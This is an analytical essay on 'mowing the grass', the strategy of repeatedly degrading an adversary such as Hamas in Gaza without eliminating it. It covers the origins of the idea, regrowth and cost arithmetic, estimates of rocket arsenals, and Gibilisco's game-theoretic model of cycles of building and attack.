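# Repeated limited disruption of an adversary: how it works and whether it needs an endpoint

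## What repeated limited disruption is and where the idea comes from

Repeated limited disruption is a strategy of damaging an adversary's capabilities at intervals without trying to eliminate the adversary. Those who adopt it expect the capabilities to return and expect to damage them again. The best-known case is Israel's conduct towards Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that took control of the Gaza Strip in June 2007. Israelis call this strategy "mowing the grass". Air strikes on nuclear and missile programmes can follow the same pattern, and so can police seizures of the servers behind criminal online services. Some writers on AI policy have proposed sabotaging rival AI projects in a similar way.

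Repeated limited disruption is a response to adversaries that are too hostile to bargain with, too entrenched to remove, and able to rebuild most of what they lose. Kirchofer, in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence by Denial*, describes the usual options against such groups as fighting a costly and risky war or ignoring the trouble in the hope that it will resolve itself, and he looks for something in between. Periodic strikes are one such option. Each round takes fewer resources than conquest would and keeps the adversary from building up undisturbed, but it is much less clear when the striking side could stop.

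### The phrase and the argument

The phrase "mowing the grass" is older than the theory. *Israel never stopped mowing the grass* (Geist Pinfold, 2026) dates its rise to the years after Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia armed movement. Israel failed to destroy Hezbollah, but few attacks followed, and Israeli officials concluded that they had deterred it. In *Likening Palestinians to Blades of Grass*, Murray (2012), a former CIA analyst, recalls a Washington seminar in early 2010 where someone mentioned the death toll of the recent Gaza war and a panellist replied that "every once in a while you have to mow the lawn". *Israel's strategy between mowing the grass or uprooting it* (2014) quotes Ethan Bronner of the New York Times, who in November 2012 called "cutting the grass" the operative metaphor for the Israeli army's approach, "a task that must be performed regularly and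 has no end".

*'Mowing the Grass'* (Inbar and Shamir, 2014), a journal article first published online in 2013, developed the metaphor into a theory. Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir both worked at the Begin-Sadat (BESA) Center for Strategic Studies, an Israeli research institute. The institute's edition, *Mowing the Grass* (2013), lists the four campaigns they examined: Operation Defensive Shield in 2002, the 2006 Lebanon war, and the Gaza operations of 2008–09 and 2012.

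Writing in The Jerusalem Post during the 2014 war, they started from the judgement that Hamas and the other armed Islamist groups in Gaza regard Israel as a theological aberration. They argued that a settlement was impossible because these groups tolerate temporary ceasefires but reject any diplomacy meant to end the conflict. They thought force could not remove Hamas either, because it has deep roots in Palestinian society and outsiders cannot re-engineer a society's politics. (They cited a Pew poll in which 35 per cent of Palestinians viewed Hamas favourably, and added that its support in Gaza was always higher.) Even if an army did end Hamas rule, they expected Israeli rule, more radical groups or chaos to follow.

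If both premises hold, force cannot achieve political goals, and Inbar and Shamir conclude that Israel should stop using it for that purpose. Force can still destroy an adversary's capabilities, and they wrote that "buying time is a legitimate goal." The best targets are capabilities that are hard and expensive to rebuild, such as the tunnels under the Gaza fence, because the length of the quiet depends on how long the rebuilding takes. In 2014 they thought that Hamas's diplomatic isolation would make rebuilding take even longer.

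Israel strikes hard only after long restraint. In the meantime it absorbs smaller attacks, and missile defence allows its civilians to lead fairly normal lives. The large operation then destroys as much as possible of what the adversary has accumulated. In the article, this attrition is the primary purpose, though Israel is also "hoping" for a temporary deterrent effect. On this account, a round is worthwhile even if Hamas is no more afraid afterwards than it was before.

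Shamir's later summary puts more emphasis on deterrence. In the BESA Center's *The End of Mowing the Grass* (2023), which he wrote two weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, he says the rounds hit capabilities, show determination and inflict heavy losses, "thereby reestablishing deterrence". Geist Pinfold likewise treats punishment, including the bombing of civilian infrastructure, as the core of the practice. This emphasis matters for judging whether the strategy works, because intelligence officers can count tunnels and rockets, at least roughly, but can't measure fear in the same way. Berman, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, point out that an adversary planning a surprise can hide that it no longer fears the consequences. Hamas's leaders seem to have done this for two years before the attack.

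Inbar and Shamir also limited their argument to hostile non-state groups. The restriction makes sense because the striking side must still be far stronger at the start of every round, and an adversary that holds territory and makes its own weapons may eventually grow too strong for that between rounds. Hamas already governed Gaza when the article came out, so the case that made the theory famous was always close to the limit of what the theory covers.

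Israel's main operations in Gaza before the present war were Cast Lead (27 December 2008 to 18 January 2009), Pillar of Defense (14 to 21 November 2012), Protective Edge (8 July to 26 August 2014) and Guardian of the Walls (10 to 21 May 2021).

### Incapacitation, deterrence and endpoints

A quiet month after a strike can have several causes, and the cause affects what to expect of the month after.

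Incapacitation reduces attacks by making the adversary less able to carry them out. A militia whose rocket workshop has burned down fires fewer rockets, even if its commanders still want to attack. Deterrence by punishment reduces attacks because the adversary expects to be punished for them. A commander with a full arsenal holds his fire because he thinks he would lose his headquarters. Deterrence by denial reduces attempts because the adversary expects them to fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of an anti-theft device on a parked car, which sends thieves to easier targets without hurting them or taking away their tools.

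Writers do not reliably keep these apart. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, defines denial as disrupting military forces ("guns") and punishment as damaging civilian values ("butter"), so a strike on a rocket depot would count as denial. Abrahams, Berman and colleagues (2020), in *Mostly Deterred*, say that retaliation may deter either by punishing attacks or by reducing the capacity for them. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces the confusion over "denial" to two separate traditions, one concerned with coercion and the other with control. Coercion aims to convince the adversary that an attack is not worth trying, while control, which is more clearly called incapacitation, takes away the option of attacking.

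The timing of later attacks helps to tell the effects apart. If a strike only incapacitated the adversary, attacks should return as it rebuilds its stockpile. If the strike deterred by punishment, the lull should continue after the stockpile is rebuilt. This test can mislead, because an adversary that has rearmed but isn't attacking may be preparing for something larger. Kirchofer, in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*, complains that most studies of the killing of militant leaders examine whether it disrupts a group's ability to function, and that too few examine whether it coerces the group.

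Under incomplete deterrence, the threat of reprisal prevents large attacks but small ones continue. Militants might fire a few mortars most weeks, for example, but hold back their long-range rockets. The state can set some rules for the violence but cannot stop it. Abrahams and colleagues call this narrow deterrence, a term they take from the strategist Lawrence Freedman.

Berman and colleagues show how such a condition can be stable. Let D_A be the damage that side A suffers. A answers by inflicting damage D_B = R_A(D_A) on side B, and B answers with D_A = R_B(D_B), where R_A and R_B are called response curves. When the slopes of the two curves multiply to less than one, the exchange settles towards the point where the curves cross. It dies down to nothing only if they cross at zero damage.

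As an invented example, suppose each side answers damage x with damage 0.5x. An attack that does 10 units of damage draws replies of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, down towards zero. Now suppose each side answers with 1 + 0.5x. The same attack draws replies of 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, down towards 2. Bigger attacks still bring bigger replies on the attacker, but the violence never reaches zero. In the model this can happen when one side gains on balance from low-level violence and the other would lose more by suppressing it than by tolerating it. A side that stops replying unilaterally gets relief at once, but it gives up the damage it would have done in reply to the next attack.

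Abrahams and colleagues borrow a model that explains why a state might let some attacks pass. In the model, Israel relies on Hamas to hold back other militants in Gaza but cannot observe how hard Hamas is trying. Punishing every mortar attack would be a heavy burden and might not make Hamas try harder. Israel therefore does best to leave small disturbances unanswered and punish large ones severely. This is close to the long restraint and sudden force that Inbar and Shamir describe, although their argument rests on a reading of the enemy's ideology, which the model does not require.

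A settled endpoint is a condition after which the interventions can stop without the danger returning. The end of the Second World War is an example, and Shamir's BESA Center paper cites it as the kind of outcome Israel cannot achieve, because its enemies will not give up fighting. Incomplete deterrence is not a settled endpoint, however long it lasts, because it depends on both sides remaining ready to retaliate.

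### What counts as success, and when it stops

States facing this kind of adversary can choose other strategies, which differ in their criteria for success and for ending the fighting.

| Strategy | What counts as success | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive victory | The adversary loses its forces and its rule | When another authority governs in its place |
| Containment | The adversary does not expand | When the adversary changes or collapses from within |
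| Counterinsurgency | The population sides with the government against the rebels | When the government can keep order by itself |
| Negotiated settlement | Both sides prefer the terms to more fighting | When both sides carry out the terms |
| Repeated limited disruption | The adversary is weaker and a period of quiet follows | At no point that the strategy itself supplies |

Shamir moved partway from the bottom row to the top row in 2023, when he called for Israel to destroy Hamas's military capabilities and end its rule in Gaza. He concedes in the same paper that Hamas as a movement is probably impossible to eradicate, and that Israel will have to go on deterring its enemies for many years. He wanted a decisive victory in Gaza but did not expect one in the longer conflict. Geist Pinfold objects that even victory in Gaza required a replacement government, which Israel neither built nor allowed,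 so Hamas cells reappeared among the population whenever the troops left. In his view, Israel talked about total victory but kept "mowing the grass", more often and more violently than before, and then extended the practice to Iran.

Yossi Kuperwasser, a former Israeli intelligence officer, proposed in the Middle East Quarterly in 2023 that victory should include denying Hamas the ability to rearm. This standard falls somewhere between the two and is stricter than a period of quiet. But somebody would have to enforce it at the crossings, and perhaps inside Gaza, for as long as Hamas wanted weapons, so the intervention might continue after the rounds of fighting ended.

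Repeated limited disruption most resembles containment, and in practice the two overlap. According to Geist Pinfold, Israel chose after 2007 to contain Hamas rather than overthrow it, used periodic operations to do so, and was satisfied each time with a return to the status quo. Classic containment, however, included a theory of how the conflict would end. George Kennan, the American diplomat who set it out in 1947, expected steady pressure to make Soviet power either break up or gradually mellow, whereas Inbar and Shamir saw no solution in sight.

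They were also impatient with Western strategic thinking, which they called "solution-oriented". Western armies in Iraq and Afghanistan tried to win over the population, and it was hard to tell from year to year whether they were succeeding. It is much easier to check whether order has been restored, and Geist Pinfold counts this among the strategy's practical attractions. But this measure can mislead. Israel was measuring quiet in the years before October 2023, and for some of that time Hamas was preparing its attack.

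Critics on the other side dispute the premise that no settlement is possible. Steve Niva, a scholar of Middle East politics, argues in MERIP's *Israel's Operation Mow the Lawn* (2012) that Israeli leaders prefer periodic force because a political settlement would require them to change the blockade of Gaza and the occupation of Palestinian land. He sees the operations as a way of governing a population indefinitely. His main evidence is the testimony of Gershon Baskin, an Israeli mediator. Israel opened the 2012 operation by killing Ahmad al-Jabari, Hamas's military commander. Baskin said that Jabari had obtained Hamas's approval only hours earlier to halt rocket fire in exchange for an easing of the blockade.

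If Baskin was right, his account is strong evidence against the need for that operation. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the conflict is intractable, because Inbar and Shamir never denied that Hamas accepts ceasefires. But it also shows a weakness in their premise, since a state that strikes each time its adversary regains strength never learns what a longer truce would have led to, and so does not test its belief that no settlement is possible.

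The strategy's defenders have found the bottom row of the table the hardest to fill in. The Jerusalem Post article says the violent struggle will not end soon, "not as long as the enemy's basic ideological motivations remain intact", but nothing in the strategy acts directly on those motivations. In a 2018 piece for the London School of Economics, where he was then a student, Ben Reiff reports a hope that repeated rounds will drain the fighters' motivation until the movement fades away. Shamir's stated aim is more modest, to lengthen the intervals between wars, and anyone with a list of dates can check whether the intervals are growing. The hope that Reiff reports needs an explanation of why people who have lost relatives and homes in one round would be less willing to fight in the next. Reiff himself expected the conflict to go on indefinitely unless one side dramatically changed its strategy.

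## How fast a damaged capability returns, and what that costs

Shamir hoped for longer intervals between wars, and their length depends partly on how fast the adversary can rebuild. The regrowth interval is the time a damaged capability needs to return to its pre-strike level. The striking side can use it to judge how soon it will face the same arsenal again, but not when the next war will come, because the adversary may wait longer or fight sooner with less.

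### From growth rate to interval

Suppose a capability of size K grows at a steady rate g, compounded continuously, and a strike destroys a share d of it. After t years the remaining (1 − d)K has grown to (1 − d)K·e^(gt). It is back at K after

T = ln(1/(1 − d)) / g

years. A capability that grows by 40 per cent a year has g = ln 1.4, or about 0.336. At that illustrative rate, losing half costs the adversary about 2.1 years and losing 80 per cent costs about 4.8. Each time the strike halves what is left, it buys one more doubling time, so going from 50 to 75 per cent destroyed gains as much time as the first 50 per cent did. It takes only half as many hits, although the targets that survive the first wave are usually the best hidden.

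Steady percentage growth is a suitable model for a capability that helps to build more of itself, such as an organisation whose trained members train the recruits. Rockets don't help to build more rockets, and a workshop with a few lathes makes roughly the same number each year whether the store is full or empty. If the adversary rebuilds b units a year, destroying a fraction d of a full stock of K units gives an interval of dK/b years, and destroying the entire stock gives only K/b years.

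Many adversaries also receive deliveries from abroad. If these add s units a year to a capability that also grows on its own, the interval becomes (1/g)·ln[(gK + s)/(g(1 − d)K + s)]. The table uses illustrative figures to compare the three cases for an initial stock of 100 units.

| Share destroyed | Growth of 40% a year | 25 units rebuilt a year | Growth of 40% a year plus 10 units delivered a year |
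|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 80% | 4.8 years | 3.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 95% | 8.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 100% | never returns | 4.0 years | 4.4 years |

Recovery times in the three cases differ by months after a modest strike but by years after a nearly complete one, because only an adversary that must rebuild from what it has left takes far longer to recover after losing almost everything. If the adversary has a workshop or patron that strikes can't reach, that limits how long any strike can delay its recovery.

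### Rocket stocks in Gaza

The 2014 war has the most complete published figures. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) estimated that the armed groups in Gaza held about 12,000 rockets beforehand, according to *Israel's Air and Missile Defense During the 2014 Gaza War* (2015) by Uzi Rubin, who once ran Israel's missile defence organisation. Rubin adds that about 9,000 of them could fly more than 15 kilometres. The IDF's own *Special Report* (2014), published in the first week of the war, gave a lower total of around 10,000. The groups then fired about 4,600 and Israel destroyed another 4,000, which left roughly a third, according to The Algemeiner's *Hamas Rocket Arsenal Restored to Pre-Protective Edge Numbers* (2016), a summary of a report by the Israeli news site Walla.

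Officials gave three different dates for the recovery. In July 2015 an officer of Israel's Southern Command said that Hamas had almost as many short-range rockets and mortar shells as before the war, according to Israel365 News' *IDF Source* (2015). According to the Walla report, the total number had recovered by March 2016, but most of the new rockets were short-range and of lower quality. At the end of January 2017, a defence official quoted in Israel365 News' *Hamas Has Restored Pre-Protective Edge Tunnel, Rocket Capabilities* (2017) said that Hamas had entirely rebuilt its military strength. If Hamas took 18 months to replace a loss of two-thirds, its stock roughly doubled every year. If it took 29 months, the stock grew by about 57 per cent a year. Both rates exceed the 40 per cent in the illustration.

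A fixed rate of production may describe the workshops better. Rubin calculates that Gaza made about 3,500 of the longer-range rockets in the 20 months before the 2014 war, or 175 a month, which he notes was close to the peak output of the much cruder Qassam rockets in the late 2000s. The workshops were making better rockets, but not many more of them. At 175 a month, replacing the 8,000 or so rockets lost in 2014 would have taken nearly four years. The total recovered sooner, probably because Hamas filled the gap with simpler rockets, as Walla's account of their quality suggests. The number of rockets can therefore recover well before the threat to distant cities does.

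The rocket estimates for 2012 and 2014 are hard to reconcile. *From Cast Lead to Protective Edge* (Cohen, Johnson and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study of the Gaza wars, gives an estimate of 15,000 rockets on the eve of the 2012 operation, made by Yiftah Shapir of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. That would mean the arsenal shrank to 12,000 by 2014. But an Israeli general told the Herzliya Conference that the number of rockets had doubled since the 2012 operation, according to BHOL's *Thousands of rockets • What do terrorists have in the Gaza Strip?*. If it doubled to 12,000, only 6,000 of the 15,000 rockets survived the eight-day operation in 2012. The militants fired about 1,500 during that operation, so Israel would have had to destroy some 7,500, nearly twice as many as it claimed to have destroyed in the seven weeks of fighting in 2014. At least one of these estimates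 is probably wrong.

By May 2021 the estimates were even further apart. The IDF estimated that Hamas alone had 7,000 rockets before the fighting, according to Israel Hayom's *How did Hamas grow its arsenal under the blockade* (2021). JINSA, an American security think tank, put the combined stock of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, the second-largest armed group in Gaza, at 23,000. A news report, *Gaza’s Rockets*, gave an Israeli intelligence estimate of about 30,000 for all the groups, including mortar rounds. Israeli officials cited in CSIS's *Israel, Hamas Exchange Missile Fires* gave a figure of about 8,000.

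Analysts also disagreed about the damage. JINSA estimated that 11,750 rockets were left after the eleven days. In The Algemeiner's *Hamas, Islamic Jihad Still Have Enough Rockets to Wage Months-Long Clashes* (2021), Michael Horowitz of the consultancy Le Beck estimated that two-thirds of the stock was left, perhaps 17,000 rockets. At 40 per cent growth a year, the stock would recover in 2.0 years on JINSA's figures and 1.2 years on Horowitz's. The launcher counts disagree even more. JINSA says that 340 of 850 launchers remained, whereas CSIS reports that Israel had destroyed 340, which would leave 510. Somebody may have confused the number destroyed with the number remaining. In the Washington Examiner's *Hamas retains robust rocket arsenal despite 11 days of Israeli strikes* (2021), an Israeli security official conceded that the operation had not eliminated the rocket capability.

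Rocket launches are easier to count than stored rockets, though counts still differ. For 2014, Israeli media counted 4,564 rockets and mortar rounds, while the two main Palestinian groups claimed 6,870. Rubin puts the average rate of fire at 215 a day in 2012 and about 100 a day in the much longer war of 2014. Mosaic's *Islamic Jihad and Hamas Are Getting Better at Making Rockets* (2022) gives his later figures: 220 a day in 2019, 400 in 2021 and 588 in 2022, when Islamic Jihad did the firing. The rates are not strictly comparable, because a group that expects a short fight can fire faster, but they show no sign that successive rounds left the militants with less firepower.

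The war that began in October 2023 destroyed far more than any earlier round. Hamas and Islamic Jihad reportedly started it with 15,000 rockets, according to Security Affairs' *Gaza Terrorists Likely Have 'A Few Hundred' Rockets Left*, or 20,000, according to an IDF estimate cited by Shusteris in *Hamas has nearly exhausted its rocket arsenal, IDF estimates*. JNS's *Hamas's remaining rocket capability* reports that by January 2025 they had between dozens and several hundred left, and that Israeli defence officials still called complete elimination unrealistic.

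If 300 of 15,000 rockets survived, the loss was 98 per cent. Returning to 15,000 would take about 11.6 years at 40 per cent growth a year, or seven years at 175 rockets a month. Hamas has started to rebuild. In June 2026 the IDF struck four firing positions that Hamas had built since the October 2025 ceasefire, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF strikes new Hamas rocket positions in Gaza*. Isaacson (2026), citing Israeli television in *Hamas is rebuilding its terror army, report says*, reports that Hamas is also running lathes to make rockets in areas that Israeli troops have not entered. Neither report gives the number of rockets Hamas now has.

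### What a strike leaves behind

Air strikes mostly destroy objects, and the people who made them still know how. Rubin writes that after the 2006 Lebanon war Iran decided to give its allies in Lebanon and Gaza their own factories, so that a blockade could not disarm them. He cites a Turkish report that Palestinian trainees went to Iran to learn the work under the motto "you can't bomb knowhow." As skill increases, the capability grows back faster from one round to the next. If experience raises the growth rate from 40 to 60 per cent a year (these figures are again invented), recovering from the loss of half the capability takes 1.5 years instead of 2.1.

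Designs survive even more easily, because anyone can copy them. Israel Hayom reports that Iranian help now consists mainly of blueprints, engineering advice and motor tests. Rubin thinks the 220-millimetre rocket the groups fired at central Israel in 2014 was probably designed for easy production in Gaza. A rebuilt workshop can start on a finished design at once, without repeating the original workshop's years of trial.

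The last column of the table shows the effect of suppliers outside the strike zone. An outside supply of 10 units a year cuts the interval after an 80 per cent loss from 4.8 years to 2.9. Cutting off that supply lengthens the next interval, but it may shorten later ones if the adversary learns to do without imports. In March 2014 the Israeli navy stopped a freighter carrying 40 long-range Syrian rockets, and Egypt's closure of the smuggling tunnels made such rockets scarce after the war. But Rubin also says that Gaza's factories expanded faster once Hamas expected trouble from Egypt's new government. Those factories had made about 38 per cent of the longer-range rockets in the 2014 stock. JINSA estimated that by 2021, 60 to 70 per cent of all projectiles in Gaza were home-made.

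Money hardly limits production of the simplest rockets. A Qassam costs $300 to $800, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How much does Hamas's rocket arsenal cost?*, so 8,000 would cost $2.4 million to $6.4 million. The US State Department has put Iran's support for Palestinian armed groups at $100 million a year. According to an Israeli army assessment described in Lebanon24's *لا بديل عن الحرب؟*, money from abroad, chiefly from Iran and Turkey, has again made Hamas's finances fairly stable. Machines, propellant chemicals and safe places to work are harder to replace than cash.

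The motive to fight survives too, and it determines how much of the available money and labour goes into weapons. An analysis in the Embassy of Israel's *The Gaza Strip one year after Operation Protective Edge* (2015) explained Hamas's restraint in the year after the war as a way to gain time for rebuilding. Cohen and colleagues report that Hamas kept digging after seven of its members died in a tunnel collapse in January 2016. In the arithmetic, a strike raises the group's growth rate if it brings in recruits and donors, and lowers it if it turns the population against the group.

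### An endless series against one elimination

A strategy without an endpoint has a cost that never stops, but the total need not be infinite if later costs count for less than present ones. Let each round cost C, let the rounds come every T years, and let r be the yearly discount rate. The cost of the whole series in today's terms is

C + C·e^(−rT) + C·e^(−2rT) + … = C/(1 − e^(−rT))

With illustrative values of C = 10 and r = 5 per cent, an endless series costs about 105 if the rounds come every two years and about 55 if they come every four. A single campaign that eliminated the adversary at a cost of 80 would be cheaper than the two-year series but more expensive than the four-year one. The striking side can also use the formula to decide how hard to hit. If harder strikes allow four years between rounds instead of two, they are cheaper overall as long as each round costs less than about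 19.

Both comparisons are sensitive to guesses. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the four-year series costs 130, so elimination at 80 appears cheaper. But elimination can fail. If it succeeds with probability p, and failure means returning to the old series, it is worth at most p times the cost of that series. At the original discount rate, an attempt with even odds of success should therefore cost no more than about 53 to beat the two-year series, or 28 to beat the four-year one. That cost must include preventing a successor from emerging in the same place.

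C is hard to state for a real war. Cohen and colleagues report that Israel lost 72 lives in the 2014 operation and suffered almost $55 million in direct damage and another $443 million in economic disruption, excluding the army's own spending. The United Nations counted 2,133 Palestinian dead, 1,489 of them civilians, while Israeli estimates put the number at 1,598 and classed three-quarters of them as combatants. On either count, more than 95% of the dead were Palestinian. A calculation that includes only the striking side's losses omits most of the deaths and will make frequent rounds look far less harmful than they are.

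### How the risk accumulates

Beyond the expense and losses of an ordinary round, each cycle also carries some chance of a disaster, such as a successful surprise attack or a war that draws in other states. If, for illustration, that chance is 3 per cent per cycle and the cycles are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n cycles is 1 − 0.97^n, which is 26 per cent over ten cycles and 53 per cent over 25. With a round every two years, 25 cycles take 50 years. With a round every four years, only about 12 cycles fit into the same period, and the chance of at least one disaster falls to 31 per cent, provided that the longer build-up does not make each cycle more dangerous.

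The outlook is much better if the risk shrinks with each cycle. If it starts at 3 per cent and halves each time, the risks add up to 6 per cent, and the chance that disaster ever strikes is just below that. An endless series is tolerable only if the risk per cycle falls fast enough for the sum to stay small. If the risk falls more slowly, to 3 per cent divided by the number of the cycle (3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on), the sum grows without limit and disaster is eventually certain, though the odds would reach one in two only after several billion cycles. For any real campaign, the sum that matters is the one over the cycles that the striking side can expect to go through.

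Four main operations before October 2023 are too few to measure such a risk in Gaza, but some of the factors behind it were growing. Rockets reached the Tel Aviv area in 2012 and the Haifa area in 2014, and in 2021 Hamas presented one with a range of 250 kilometres. Israel's defences also improved. By Israeli figures, which the physicist Theodore Postol disputes, the share of threatening rockets that got past the Iron Dome interceptors fell from 16 per cent in 2012 to about 10 per cent in 2014, but the number of launches roughly tripled between those two wars. Iron Dome also could not stop the ground force that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had meanwhile built, reportedly five brigades strong by October 2023 and able to seize Israeli territory.

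## Why adversaries rebuild what will be destroyed again

The arithmetic of regrowth assumes that the adversary will rebuild, even if it expects another strike. In *Mowing the grass*, an article with almost the same title as Inbar and Shamir's, Michael Gibilisco (2023) asks why a group would build capacity that it expects the government to destroy, and why the government would attack if it expects the group to rebuild.

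In Gibilisco's game, cycles of building and attack can appear without revenge, which would answer the first question, or poor intelligence, which might answer the second. Both sides are calculating and well informed, and neither is punishing the other for past conduct.

### The game and its three equilibria

The game has one armed group and one government. In each period, the group decides whether to invest in its capacity, and the government sees the investment before it decides whether to attack. Capacity lasts until the government uses resources to destroy it, so the group can benefit from one investment for many periods. After an attack, the government has quiet until the group rebuilds. The game has no last period. If it did, an attack in that period would bring no later quiet. The group never grows into a rival power, which is the danger in Peter Schram's model of rising states.

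An equilibrium is a pair of plans where neither side would gain by changing only its own plan. Gibilisco finds three equilibria when attacking and building are both expensive enough that neither side would act in every period regardless.

In the deterrence equilibrium, the group never builds because the government would attack any group with high capacity. The threat is believable because a single attack would bring permanent quiet. This is deterrence by denial, since the group would lose only the resources it had put into building. There is no fighting, but the quiet lasts only while the government stands ready to attack, so it is not a settled endpoint.

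In the rampant-terrorism equilibrium the group always builds and the government never attacks. An attack would be a waste, because the group would be back at full strength in the next period.

In the mowing-the-grass equilibrium, the group sometimes builds and the government sometimes attacks, and neither can predict exactly when the other will act. The cycle depends on this uncertainty, because a group certain of an attack would not build, a group certain of being left alone would build at once, and a government certain of immediate rebuilding would not attack. Each side is willing to either act or hold off only when it is unsure of the other to just the right degree.

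Neither side has to choose at random for this to happen. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) explains that the same frequencies emerge when each player knows its own payoffs and is slightly unsure of its opponent's. For example, a cabinet's willingness to launch an operation might depend on an election or a hostage negotiation, but militants would see only that the attacks come irregularly.

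### A worked example

The following game simplifies Gibilisco's, using invented numbers and only two levels of capacity, low and high. At the start of each period, a low-capacity group may build to high capacity, which lowers its payoff by 2. The government sees whether capacity is high and may attack at once. An attack lowers the government's payoff by 5, returns the group to low capacity and prevents that period's harm. In each period that high capacity survives, the group gains 1 and the government loses 1. Both sides value the next period's payoffs at 0.9 times the present period's.

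Take the group first. It must be indifferent between building and staying weak, and staying weak for ever pays 0. Let W be the value to the group of having high capacity when the government is about to decide. If the government attacks with probability a, then

W = (1 − a)(1 + 0.9W).

Building costs 2, so the group is indifferent when W = 2. That gives 2 = 2.8(1 − a), and a is about 0.29.

The government must be indifferent between attacking and tolerating high capacity. Tolerating it for ever costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Attacking costs 5 now plus 0.9L, where L is the expected cost of starting a period against a low-capacity group. The two are equal when L is 5.56. If the group builds with probability b, then

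L = 10b + (1 − b)·0.9L = 10b + 5(1 − b),

and b is about 0.11.

So a weak group builds in about one period in nine, and the government attacks a strong one in about two periods out of seven. A weak group ends the period strong if it builds and escapes attack, which happens with probability 0.11 × 0.71, or 0.079. A strong group becomes weak with probability 0.286. In the long run, the group has high capacity at the end of about 22 per cent of periods (0.079/(0.079 + 0.286)).

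On average, the group gains nothing from the campaign and would do as well by never building. Once the government faces a strong group, it does no better than if it had resolved never to attack. It gains only from the group's hesitation to rebuild, which reduces the government's loss from facing a weak group to 5.56, compared with 10 under rampant terrorism and zero under deterrence.

The cycle is fragile because the other two equilibria exist at the same costs. Suppose the group's chance of building rose from 11 to 15 per cent. Attacking at every sighting would then cost the government 11.8 over time, against 10 for never attacking, so it would stop attacking, and the group would build even more. At 5 per cent, attacking at every sighting would cost only 7.3, so the government would always attack and the group would give up building. Players who adjusted by trial and error would probably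 end up in rampant terrorism or deterrence. A cycle can be rational in the model, but it lasts only if the players' expectations are finely balanced.

### Why higher costs can have the opposite effect

Gibilisco's most surprising results concern what happens when costs change and the two sides settle into the new mixture. The simplified game reproduces them.

| Case | Chance that a weak group builds | Chance that the government attacks a strong one | Periods that end with high capacity | Average periods between attacks |
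|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 11% | 29% | 22% | 11.5 |
| Building costs 3 instead of 2 | 11% | 19% | 32% | 13.3 |
| Building costs 1 instead of 2 | 11% | 47% | 11% | 10.1 |
| Attacking costs 6 instead of 5 | 7% | 29% | 16% | 16.0 |

Raising the cost of building makes the group strong more often. At a cost of 3, the group would keep building only if it expected its capacity to last longer, so the cycle can continue only if attacks become rarer. The group then builds as often as before and keeps what it builds for longer.

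Raising the cost of an attack has the reverse effect. The government will attack at a cost of 6 only if the quiet afterwards lasts longer, so the group must build less often. The expected cost to a government facing a weak group falls from 5.56 to 4.44, even though each attack costs more.

Tsebelis had earlier analysed the same logic using drivers who may speed and police who may patrol. If the police always patrolled, nobody would speed, so the police would stop patrolling, drivers would speed again, and the patrols would resume. In the only equilibrium, drivers speed some of the time and police patrol some of the time, and a heavier fine reduces patrolling but not speeding. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a thinking opponent like the weather, as if its behaviour had a fixed probability.

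In *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003) deliberately treat the adversary much like a natural process. They borrow a model of pollution control in which a group's capacity drifts upwards with random fluctuations. Because a large operation has a high fixed cost, the government should let capacity reach a trigger level and then cut it far back. In their simulation, the trigger is about 500 units and the operation reduces capacity to 250. Capacity then takes a little over three years to grow back if the government does nothing to slow it. Between operations, the government should also slow the growth, for instance by intercepting weapons and money. If growth is slow enough, this alone can hold capacity steady, and large operations become rare.

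Keohane and Zeckhauser's model comes close to a mathematical case for mowing the grass, but its results differ from Gibilisco's. When operations become more expensive, Keohane and Zeckhauser's government lets the adversary grow stronger before attacking, whereas Gibilisco's faces a weaker adversary. Slowing the adversary's growth helps in their model, while in his a higher cost of building leads to more high-capacity terrorism. The results differ because the group in Gibilisco's model adjusts its building to the attacks it expects, and the group in theirs does not. Their model therefore fits a workshop that produces at full speed whatever the government does, while his fits a leadership that weighs each investment against the chance of losing it.

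### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments have tested the police version of this logic. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) divided 196 people into inspectors and potential thieves, who could steal real money from each other over 30 periods. A thief gained 5 points from each theft and lost either 6 or 25 if caught. If everyone had played the equilibrium strategy, half of the potential thieves would have stolen at either level of punishment, while the inspection rate would have been 83 per cent under the lower punishment and 20 per cent under the higher.

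Inspections did fall, but by much less. In typical periods the inspection rate was 48–64 per cent under the low punishment and 31–56 per cent under the high one. Theft also fell, from 54–72 per cent to 33–52 per cent. People responded to their own incentives as well as their opponents'. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) adds that people learn only slowly in this situation. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) reports an experiment with 200 subjects that changed the inspectors' rewards instead. Stronger rewards reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but they also increased inspections, which the theory does not predict.

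If militants behave like these subjects, higher building costs will deter some of them. In the simplified game, this effect would not have to be large to keep capacity from being high more often than before. With a building cost of 3 and the attack rate at its new level of 19 per cent, the chance of building would have to fall from 11 to about 6.5 per cent.

The experiments provide less evidence about the other result. When policing becomes more expensive, Tsebelis's model predicts more crime, because officers will enforce the law only if they expect to catch more offenders. When attacks become more expensive, Gibilisco's model predicts less building, because the government will attack only if it expects less rebuilding. Rauhut's finding that better-rewarded inspectors face less theft therefore supports the general idea that one side's incentives change the other side's behaviour, but not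 the claim that expensive attacks weaken militants. The police game also has no steady outcome that the players move towards over time.

### The calibration to Gaza

Gibilisco chose the full model's parameters so that its behaviour resembled the record of rockets fired from Gaza over time. He then asked what would happen if the incentives changed, and found what he calls a "peace-making dilemma". Changing the government's incentives would have comparatively little effect on the conflict in the long run. Changing the militants' incentives to acquire capacity would make either high-capacity terrorism or government attacks more frequent.

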